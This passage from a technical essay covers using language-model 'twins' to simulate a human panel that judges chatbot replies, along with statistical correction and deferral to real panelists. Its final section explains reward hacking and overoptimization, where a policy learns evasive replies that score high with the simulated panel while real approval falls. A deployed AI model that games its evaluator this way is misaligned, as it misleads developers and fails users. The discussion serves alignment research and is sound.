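The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the records of real respondents to the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each profile contained the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants answered the survey, received short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

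| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After a sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

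The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. After the information stage, support for resuming in Qwen's simulated panel was 61.4 per cent, close to the real panel's 59.3, but only because it had fallen by 28 points while the real panel's had risen slightly. A forecast that nobody on the real panel would change their mind would have put the final share at 57 per cent, about two points off, while the simulated debates were off by 10 to 29 points.

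These percentages exclude undecided people, so they don't show the largest change in the real panel, where the undecided share fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent. As a result, support for resuming grew from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. Deliberation mostly helped people make up their minds, and those who did so split much like those who already had. When the simulated participants could also say they were undecided, between 11 and 67 per cent did so at the start and between 0 and 27 per cent at the end. To match the real panel's final split between resuming, halting and undecided, between 13 and 29 per cent of them would have had to answer differently.

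A further experiment suggests why the debates resembled monologues. Each simulated participant received the same argument against its current position, with a different label for the source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert, and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. All six models gave less weight to an argument from a fellow participant than to the same argument without a source.

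Whether the models remembered the real result had little to do with the failure. All six correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume when asked directly, and giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The test put the simulations at a disadvantage in some respects. Profiles with five attributes contain almost nothing about a person's opinions, and such thin profiles predict individuals poorly in other studies too, so the wrong starting shares don't show how twins with 40 recorded verdicts would do. Even with these profiles, the models usually identified the more supportive of two real groups when the groups differed by more than five points at the start. The simulated discussion consisted of three rounds of a few sentences, whereas the real one lasted three days and included experts, questions and moderators. The researchers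 had also turned off the models' reasoning. The poll's organisers had not released individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the simulated panelists who changed their minds match the real people who did.

Richer records would probably improve the simulated panelists' starting views, but it is less clear that they would make the panelists respond to each other, since even personas with full life stories reached the same final views without the others. Telling the simulated Shin-Kori participants their respondents' real first answers brought the final shares closer to the panel's, but mostly because the participants stayed on the side they were given.

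### Learning from recorded discussions

Training on real conversations is more promising. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing controversial statements, such as one on whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, chatted with the other three one at a time, and rated it again. The researchers then built a simulated twin of each person from their demographics, first rating, reason for that rating, and first public post, so each twin started with that person's views.

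Untrained twins agreed with each other too quickly. The spread of private ratings within a group (its standard deviation) fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among untrained twins run on a small Llama model. Among twins fine-tuned on other groups' conversations, it fell by 0.06. Fine-tuning also helped on topics absent from the training data, but the twins still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions changed.

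Chuang and colleagues link the excess agreement to twins moving too far towards their partners' views. This may be compatible with the finding that simulated participants discount their peers, though the two seem to conflict. If every twin drifts towards the same moderate position, those with extreme views will usually appear to be moving towards their partners, even if their partners didn't influence them. Running each twin alone, with no input from its partner, would show how much of the movement comes from this drift.

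The invented panel has no recorded discussions to train on. The organiser could create some by having the panelists discuss a few dozen cases and recording their verdicts before and after. Any simulation of the panelists' considered views on other cases should then have to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind, a test that the Shin-Kori simulations failed.

### Representatives judged by the group's result

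A simulated participant might not have to reproduce what a person would say. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* defines a good representative as one that leads the group process to an equivalent outcome. Let ω be the result when the real people take part and ω̃ the result when representatives replace some of them. If g_i(ω) measures how much participant i values a result, the representatives are equivalent when

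$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_i(\tilde\omega)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[g_i(\omega)\right] \quad \text{for every participant } i$$

The equality has to hold for every group process, and every way of valuing results, that the representatives are meant to serve.

The researchers argue that copying a person's utterances is both too strict a standard and too lax. It is too strict because wording often makes no difference. If a panelist would call a draft reply to the daughter "too blunt" and her representative calls it "harsh", the group will probably revise it in the same way. It is too lax because small deviations can grow as the process continues. A representative that sounds just like the panelist but doesn't mention the mother's illness could lead the group to a different reply.

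The researchers tested the idea using 1,662 sessions with 2,290 people in the UK. In these sessions, groups of three to five looked for common ground on political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write the criticisms. A model's prompt contained the person's opinion on the question, the draft, and their opinions and criticisms on other questions. They tested the models on people and questions that had not appeared in training.

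When untrained models wrote the criticisms, the revised statements were significantly less acceptable to the people they represented. Fine-tuned models caused little or no loss of acceptability, even when they replaced the whole group. Past opinions and criticisms helped the models much more than demographics did, and adding demographics to that information made almost no difference.

These are good results for a narrow task. The real people had already written their opinions on the question, so the models didn't have to work out anyone's starting view. They also didn't have to predict whether anyone would change their mind. A model measured acceptability by predicting each person's agreement, and the researchers say human endorsement would be a firmer test. They recommend using such representatives to try out decision procedures before real use, and do not propose them as substitutes for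 people who are accountable for a decision.

Outcome equivalence also has a weakness as a standard for a representative panel. The researchers observed that their mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms, so replacing one person often changed the statement very little, however poor the replacement. The problem is worse under majority vote, where a dissenter whose representative always sides with the majority counts as perfectly represented. An organiser who relies on this standard still needs to test separately how faithfully each representative reflects the person it replaces.

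### Predicted rankings in the Habermas Machine

The mediator in those sessions was the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. It predicts participants' preferences, but real people still take part.

Suppose five panelists discuss how a chatbot should answer the daughter whose mother is ill. Each writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many candidate group statements, and a second model, called a personalised reward model, uses each panelist's opinion to predict how she would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show the group, without letting near-identical candidates split the vote. The panelists then rank the selected statements themselves and criticise the winner in writing. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the panelists rank those before choosing between the first winner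 and the revised one.

In the experiments, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus. Groups also became less divided, in that the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal grew by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

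The predicted rankings determine which statements the group sees. If the model misjudges a panelist, the selection may be worse, but she can still rank those statements low and write a criticism. In a simulated panel, the mistaken prediction would count as her vote. Predicting the rankings is also easier because each person has just written down what she thinks about the question. The method therefore can't label 200,000 cases, since the panelists would have to give their opinions on every one.

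Filtering can still do harm that participants can't see, since they never learn which statements the model discarded. If the model predicts poorly for people who write in non-standard English, for example, statements they would have liked may not reach anyone. Tessler, Evans and their co-authors suggest showing participants the model's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes.

### Using simulations to find arguments

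Jang and colleagues propose a more modest use for simulated debate: collecting arguments for people to consider. This use doesn't require the simulation to predict how many people hold a view or who would change their mind. In the case of the ill mother, the arguments might include that the daughter could regret her decision if her mother dies, that relatives may be using the illness to pressure her, and that she asked for help with a message, not advice.

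The debates did produce a range of arguments. Two AI judges counted an average of 2.3 distinct reasons per persona in the first contribution and 4.1 by the end, and 76 per cent of personas gave reasons for both sides. This range didn't depend on letting the personas change position. In a smaller comparison, debates in which personas kept their starting positions produced about as many reasons, and a larger share of the personas argued both sides.

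Nobody has measured whether these are the arguments that real people would raise. Even a long list can leave out a consideration that matters to a small religious group, and the similarity of the personas suggests that such gaps are likely. The organiser can check by having some real panelists discuss a case, separately generating arguments about the same case, and counting how many of the panelists' arguments are missing from the generated list.

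Generated arguments can also influence the people who read them. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44 per cent of the participants who discussed policy with a chatbot said it had changed their views. The six chatbots had very similar effects, so drawing arguments from several models may not remove a slant they share. It would be safer for the organiser to record each panelist's verdict and reasons first, then show her the generated arguments and ask for her verdict again. The organiser could give a random half of the panel a list compiled by people instead, to test whether the source of the arguments affects the panel's final verdicts.

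## Correcting simulated verdicts and returning cases to the real panel

An organiser can use a few more hours of the panel's time for two tasks. The first is to correct an average over many cases, such as how often panelists prefer a new chatbot's replies to the old one's, and a small random sample of real verdicts is enough for this. The second is to decide which individual cases need real people because the simulated label may be wrong. A method can correct an average almost perfectly without showing which labels are wrong.

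### Correcting an average

Suppose the developer has 10,000 requests, each with one reply from the old chatbot and one from the new. Across all of them, 70 per cent of the simulated verdicts favour the new reply. The organiser draws 200 cases at random and gives one to each panelist. For these 200 pairings, 72 per cent of the simulated verdicts favour the new reply, but only 60 per cent of the real ones do. The simulation was 12 points too high on the sample, so the organiser subtracts 12 points from the overall figure and gets 58 per cent.

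Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. For case c, let f_c be the simulated verdict and v_c the real one, with 1 for the new reply and 0 for the old. If there are N cases in all and the random sample S contains n of them, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} f_c \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c \in S}\left(v_c - f_c\right)$$

The first term is the simulated average over all the cases, and the second is the average gap between real and simulated verdicts in the sample. Because the sample is random, its average gap is an unbiased estimate of the average gap over all N cases, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the real average, however inaccurate the simulation is. If every simulated verdict had favoured the new reply, the estimate would be 1.00 + (0.60 − 1.00), or 0.60, which is the average of the 200 real verdicts.

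The guarantee comes from the fresh random sample, which a good record on other questions can't replace. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the tests where people had shown none.

Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the correction does not remove any bias from non-response, so the 58 per cent is an estimate for the panel and not necessarily for the public.

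### When the correction adds precision

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The variance of the corrected average is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v-f)}{n}$$

With 10,000 cases the first term is negligible. The average of the real verdicts alone has variance Var(v)/n, so the simulation helps only if the gap v − f varies less than the verdicts do. The 200 pairings in the example might divide as follows.

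| | Simulated verdict for the new reply | Simulated verdict for the old reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real verdict for the new reply | 102 | 18 |
| Real verdict for the old reply | 42 | 38 |

The simulation matches the real verdict in 140 of 200 cases, or 70 per cent. But the gap between simulated and real verdicts has a variance of 0.286, compared with 0.24 for the real verdicts alone. The corrected estimate therefore has a typical error of 3.8 percentage points, so the organiser would have done better to use the plain average of the 200 real verdicts, which has a typical error of 3.5 points.

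The remedy is to multiply every f by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The best weight is the covariance of v and f divided by the variance of f, which is 0.39 here. The estimate becomes 59 per cent, with a typical error of 3.2 points. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated verdicts, the best weight reduces the variance to about Var(v)(1 − ρ²)/n, the same as n/(1 − ρ²) real verdicts would give alone. In the example ρ is 0.35, so adding simulated verdicts on 10,000 cases makes the estimate from 200 real verdicts about as precise as one from 229.

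The correction doesn't fix individual verdicts or show which ones are wrong. If the sample is typical, about 2,900 of the other 9,800 simulated verdicts are wrong. Lowering every predicted probability by 12 points wouldn't help much, because it would flip the verdicts in the closest cases, including some that were right, and leave the confident errors unchanged.

### How much human data this saves

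*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of simulating answers to a diet survey and two opinion questions, and corrected each with 100 real answers. Correction with a tuned weight reduced the error in the simulated averages from 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the method, to 3 to 5 per cent. However, the tuned weights on the simulated answers were only about 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected averages depended mostly on the 100 real answers. The best method was equivalent to having 7 per cent more real answers on average, and 14 per cent more on the diet survey. With the full weight of 1, every method was less precise than the real answers alone, as in the invented example.

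The researchers also tested different ways of dividing 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning the language model and correcting its output. The error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the measured gap between its answers and the real ones would be too small.

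Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 health and opinion outcomes from two US surveys. They predicted each outcome from facts such as age, education and occupation, and used a census bureau file of more than three million people as the large set. Conventional statistical models gave the equivalent of 7 to 12 per cent more respondents, while the best language models gave less than 3 per cent. Language models are more useful when nobody has answered the question before. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

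Digital twins have done no better. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Twin-2K-500 twins could make up the shortfall when a study recruited only 90 per cent of its planned participants. By the formula above, replacing a tenth of the participants requires ρ² above 0.1, or a correlation above about 0.32. Across 12 experiments, the median correlation between people and their twins was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. The researchers measured these correlations within each experimental condition, so reproducing the average effect did not raise them. In 500 simulated recruitment shortfalls per experiment, the twins never made up for the missing tenth.

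One of those experiments tested whether the framing of a choice changes people's decisions. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 in people), but their responses had a correlation of only 0.003 with those of individuals. A simulation can therefore be roughly right on average and still barely reduce the amount of human data needed.

An organiser will probably save at most a tenth of the real verdicts. A model fitted to 40 verdicts on similar cases might do better than these survey simulations, and the organiser can check this without collecting more verdicts, because the random sample used to correct the average also gives an estimate of ρ.

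### Spending verdicts where correction is hardest

The organiser can gain more by choosing carefully where to collect real verdicts. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, define a question's rectification difficulty as the variance that remains after the best use of the simulation. For an average, this is Var(v)(1 − ρ²). If group q of cases has difficulty A_q, importance w_q and a cost of c_q per verdict, the number of verdicts to collect on it follows the rule

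$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

The variance for group q is A_q/n_q, so one more verdict reduces it by roughly A_q/n_q². If verdicts cost the same in every group and the groups are equally important, the best allocation makes this reduction equal across groups, which is why n_q is proportional to the square root of A_q.

For instance, suppose the difficulty is 0.04 for cases about medical information and 0.16 for cases about family conflict. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, so an organiser who can collect 300 verdicts should collect 100 on medical cases and 200 on family cases. The two variances then add up to 0.0012, which is 10 per cent less than the 0.00133 from an even split.

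The organiser doesn't know how difficult each question is before asking anybody, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted difficulty from the question's wording, using past questions that had both real and simulated answers. Compared with asking equal numbers of people each question and using no simulation, their method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4 per cent on the Twin-2K-500 data and 10.5 per cent on a large US election survey. Adding simulation while keeping the numbers equal reduced it by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from moving people between questions. The best weight on the simulation was zero for 26 of the 68 Twin-2K-500 questions and 40 of the 133 election survey questions.

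Every group of cases should get some real verdicts, even if the allocation is uneven. Bang and colleagues compared two ways of allocating an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with a simulation gave estimates equivalent to surveying 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions, then putting those results in the prompt to simulate the other half, gave estimates equivalent to surveying 72.

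Including real results in the prompt can greatly improve estimates of the views of a group within the panel. In the same study, the best language model's estimates for demographic and political groups were as accurate as asking 27 members of the group, or 163 members when the prompt included the real result for the whole population. The model's errors for a group were similar to its errors for the whole population, so providing the overall result removed much of both.

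But a shared correction can increase the error for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to all the simulated diet answers, the error fell for six of the seven groups they report but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. An organiser who plans to publish a figure for older panelists needs some real verdicts from older panelists to check it.

### Two reasons for a tied vote

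To get training labels, the organiser has to choose which cases to return to the panel. A close simulated vote can mean either that the real panel would split or that the simulation can't predict what the panel would choose, so closeness alone is an ambiguous reason to return a case.

In one invented case, a user wants help reporting a neighbour who seems to be working while claiming disability benefit. The panelists have already judged a dozen cases about reporting other people, and those verdicts predict fairly reliably which panelists would want the chatbot to help. The simulated vote is 100 to 100, and the real panel would split 104 to 96.

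In another case, a user asks for a birthday message to herself in the voice of her dead father. No panelist has judged anything similar, so every simulated panelist is about equally likely to choose either reply. The simulated vote is again 100 to 100, but the real panel would favour writing the message by 180 to 20.

The developer doesn't know p, the share of the real panel that would choose reply A, but can describe what the model implies about it with a probability distribution whose mean is m. The variance of a single verdict then has two parts:

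$$m(1-m) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The first part measures disagreement among panelists, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures the model's uncertainty about the panel, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Both cases have m = 0.5 and a total of 0.25. For the neighbour, p is almost certainly close to 0.5, so nearly all of the 0.25 comes from disagreement. For the dead father, suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Disagreement then contributes 0.09 and epistemic uncertainty contributes 0.16.

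Collecting more real verdicts reduces uncertainty about how the panel would judge a case, but it doesn't resolve disagreement among the panel's members. Asking the panel about the neighbour would mostly confirm that its members are evenly split, while asking about the dead father would settle the label.

The developer can check whether the simulation has too little evidence about a case by refitting it to random halves of the panel's verdicts and measuring how much the predicted vote share changes, or by counting how many similar cases the panel has judged. But a simulation can also produce a stable, lopsided vote that is wrong. Suppose a care home wants its chatbot to keep lonely residents company every evening. The simulated panel approves by 190 to 10, but the real panel would object by 140 to 60. If the error comes from a pro-technology bias in the language model behind every simulated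 panelist, the simulated vote will be lopsided and refitting will barely change it.

### Testing signs of uncertainty

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested whether a developer can separate disagreement from ignorance using only a language model's predictions and some existing labels. The method estimates how many real labels a prediction is worth, then treats a case as uncertain when the sum of that number and the number of labels already collected is small.

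In the first test, the model read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out. The randomness of a die stood in for disagreement in a panel. The estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the randomness of the die. The model's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 15 when it was informative enough to make the predictions nearly perfect.

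The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Collecting labels for the tenth of the pairs with the greatest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which was statistically no worse than choosing by estimated ignorance. The model's ignorance was about the same for every pair, so the number of existing labels was the only useful difference between them. An organiser could therefore start with the simple rule of returning the cases least like any that the panel has judged.

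In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether models are uncertain about the cases that divide people. Eight image classifiers labelled everyday objects and facial expressions that several people had also labelled. A single classifier's uncertainty had a correlation with human disagreement of 0.24 to 0.35 for objects and 0.41 to 0.55 for expressions. All eight classifiers agreed on 50.4 per cent of the object images and 33.5 per cent of the expression images even though people were divided.

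Those percentages overstate the problem, because a single dissenting annotator made an image count as divided, and about 50 people labelled each object. The developers had also trained the classifiers on one label per image, which hides disagreement. Still, when people disagreed about a facial expression, the classifiers disagreed with each other only 54 per cent of the time. Language models seem to have similar trouble. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a comparison across several tasks in which they generally predicted human disagreement poorly.

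Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for a better sign in the reasons AI agents give. Five agents, all copies of one language model, judged 1,000 social media comments from a hate speech dataset. Each agent was told to emphasise a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and decided whether to keep or remove each comment, with a written justification. The researchers measured how similar the five justifications were and whether at least four of the five decisions matched. They expected the most contested comments to be those on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions.

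| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Number of comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Mostly the same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Mostly the same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Divided | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Divided | 127 | 0.81 |

The combined signal correlated at 0.41 with human disagreement, compared with 0.34 for the split in the agents' votes alone. Within the 127 comments in the last row, the correlation was 0.52. Given one comment from the most contested quarter and one from the rest, the signal ranked them correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the vote split. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement reached 73 per cent. The signal did better than a simple measure of how much the justifications differed, but not when all five agents had the same instructions.

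This is a real but modest improvement. Most of the difference in the table comes from whether the agents' decisions were divided, which a vote count already shows. The second row also fits the theory poorly. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when reasons and decisions both match, but people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones in the first row. However, 41 comments is a small group. They also say their method can't tell a conflict of values from missing context or careless annotation.

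Lail also disagrees with Wawer and Chudziak about which cases people should judge. Lail would send people the cases where the model lacks information and leave those where people genuinely disagree to the model, while Wawer and Chudziak would send people the contested cases. If the aim is accurate labels, Lail's approach makes better use of the panel's time. But an organiser may think that people should decide divisive questions even when a simulation could predict the split. It would be sensible to reserve a separate share of the panel's time for each kind of case, because a single uncertainty score would not distinguish between them.

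### A rule for returning cases

Sending a case to real panelists instead of accepting the simulated verdict is called deferral. If accurate labels are the aim, the decision depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the simulated winner is wrong, and ε the chance that the returned case still gets the wrong winner because only some panelists judge it. If a wrong label costs L and returning the case costs H, the organiser should return it when

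$$(q - \varepsilon)\,L > H$$

Suppose the organiser pays panelists $20 an hour. A three-minute verdict then costs $1, and 27 verdicts cost $27. Suppose also that the organiser judges the cost of a wrong label to be $100. Returning a case to the panel for 27 verdicts is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a wrong label by more than 27 percentage points.

| Case | Simulated vote | Estimated q | ε | Value of returning it | Return? |
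|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the neighbour | 100–100 | 0.50 | 0.41 | $9 | No |
| Message from the dead father | 100–100 | 0.50 | 0.00 | $50 | Yes |
| Evening company in the care home | 190–10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | $2 | No |

The panel is so evenly split in the neighbour case that 27 panelists would pick the wrong winner about 41 per cent of the time. A wrong label also does less harm there, since almost as many panelists prefer the other reply. If the developer trains on vote shares, the simulated 50 per cent is already close to the panel's true share. In the care home case, the rule fails because the estimate of q is wrong.

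The organiser can estimate q by grouping the validation cases by how uncertain the simulation was and counting the wrong winners in each group. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a threshold set by hand or tuned on validation data doesn't formally guarantee the error rate among accepted verdicts. Two earlier methods, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, choose a threshold that guarantees a given level of agreement with people when an AI judge compares two replies. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this to choices among several replies. Its method first narrows the replies to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer, then either picks from the shortlist or abstains. These guarantees cover the average over accepted cases, so an unusual type of case can still have a much higher error rate.

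In practice, the panel's time may determine the threshold. Ten more hours from each of the 200 panelists would produce 40,000 verdicts, enough for 27 people to judge each of about 1,480 cases, or 0.7 per cent of the 200,000. The organiser would start with the cases most worth returning and stop when the hours ran out. The hours would cover more cases if the organiser asked only a few people about each one at first. If nine panelists in ten favour one reply, a majority of five chosen at random will favour it too 99 per cent of the time, so the organiser needs to ask more people only when the first five are divided.

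The developer may want to combine the real verdicts on a returned case with the simulated share. Bang and colleagues show that if a simulation is as informative as r respondents, the best estimate counts its prediction as r extra people. But r is an average over many questions, and the simulation is weakest on returned cases. If 24 of 27 panelists want the message from the dead father, counting a simulated share of 50 per cent as 23 extra people would lower the share from 89 to 71 per cent. The organiser should therefore measure r on returned cases only.

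### Random checks of confident cases

A rule based on uncertainty never returns the care home case. To find such errors, the organiser has to send the panel a random share of the cases that the rule would accept. A second language model can't replace this check. When the best simulator in the study by Bang and colleagues missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

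Suppose the organiser reserves 300 of the 1,480 returned cases for random checks. If one accepted case in 100 has a confident error like the one about the care home, the checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. They are less likely to reveal a rarer problem, which matters because errors can be concentrated in a few places. In the same study, the worst tenth of questions caused half of the best simulator's squared error. When the panel finds a confident error, the organiser should look for similar cases and return some of those too.

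The random checks also matter because the developer will probably add the returned cases to the training data and refit the simulation, and these cases are not typical. For example, a simulation might be confident about 9,000 of 10,000 cases and uncertain about the other 1,000. Suppose real panelists would prefer the more cautious reply in 30 per cent of the confident cases and 60 per cent of the uncertain ones, or 33 per cent overall. If the organiser returns 500 of the uncertain cases (half) and 90 of the confident ones (1 per cent), panelists will prefer the cautious reply in 55 per cent of the returned cases. A simulation refitted to these cases may become too cautious on ordinary requests, unless it can distinguish the two types of case.

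The standard correction is to weight each returned case by 1/π_c, where π_c is the probability that the organiser would return it. The 500 uncertain cases each count as 2 and the 90 confident ones as 100, which brings the average back to 33 per cent. The same weights adapt prediction-powered inference to a sample that isn't equally likely to include every case:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} f_c \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c\ \text{returned}} \frac{v_c - f_c}{\pi_c}$$

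If the organiser returned no confident cases to the panel, their π_c would be zero, and no weighting could recover what the panel thinks of them. Returning only a very small share makes the estimate noisy. With one verdict per case and weights of 100, the 33 per cent estimate has a typical error of more than four percentage points, and halving that error would take about 360 random checks instead of 90.

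When choosing a case to return to the real panel, the organiser has to record the probability with which it was chosen, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that later. Some of the randomly checked verdicts should also be kept out of training so that they can be used to correct the next version's averages. This correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones, and a policy trained on simulated verdicts will soon write replies that differ from those in the old cases.

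## Training a model against a simulated panel

A simulated panel that does well on a fixed test set may still be unsafe to train against, because training makes all replies with high simulated scores more common, including those the simulation wrongly rates above what the real panel would.

In the case of the ill mother, a model might acknowledge the daughter's pain, say there are good reasons for both distance and contact, add that only she can decide, and suggest talking to someone she trusts. The reply would contain no message to the mother and no advice. It would sound balanced to every twin. Twins of panelists who value autonomy would score it highly because it leaves the decision to her, and twins of family-minded panelists would do so because it mentions contact. The real panelists would find it evasive because the daughter asked for help and got none.

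Suppose that one in a hundred of the starting policy's replies is evasive, and that the simulated panel wrongly scores evasive replies above all others. A test on 1,000 random replies would include about ten of them, so misjudging them all would lower the simulation's accuracy by only one percentage point. But suppose the policy writes 100 replies to each request and sends the one with the highest simulated score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The chance that at least one of the 100 is evasive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, so users would receive evasive replies to 63 per cent of their requests. With 500 candidates per request, that would rise to 99 per cent.

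*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that strong optimisation moves a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality such as length, deference and formatting. A balanced tone could easily be another such sign.

### How real approval rises and then falls

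Overoptimization means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while real approval stalls or falls. Measuring it with people would take many verdicts, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

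Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The change in the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α reflects how much real quality the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

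For a best-of-n curve with invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the real gain is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the gain is 1. In general, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the developer can convert d into a number of candidates.

| Candidate replies per request | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
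| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The simulated score rises with each row because the best of more candidates scores higher on average. A developer who looks only at that score therefore cannot tell that real approval peaked at 147 candidates. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 2.7 when α is 1 and β is 0.5.

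Random noise in the simulated scores would not produce such a fall. If the errors were normally distributed, independent of real quality and had half its variance, real quality would still rise by two thirds of a point, on average, for each extra point of simulated score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to errors that grow as the policy's replies move away from those the reward model learned from. They also warn that their curves may not apply to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

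Training directly on labelled pairs doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that use no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

For a panel with few verdicts, the most useful later result comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the average real gain can't exceed

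$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of real quality among replies, K is the permitted divergence (d²), M is the number of recorded comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), letting the policy move further doesn't raise the ceiling. For the invented panel, with M at 8,000 verdicts and p at 0.01, that threshold is a K of about 5.1, or a d of about 2.3. Ten times as many verdicts would raise the ceiling by only 20 per cent.

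The 40 million simulated verdicts don't count towards M, because the developer derived them from the 8,000 real ones. The language model behind the simulation does add general knowledge about people, which the theory doesn't account for, but that knowledge introduces errors of its own.

Aouad and colleagues checked how the peak gain depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With their smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. Like the earlier study, this one used a model in place of people.

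### Whether a jury resists exploitation

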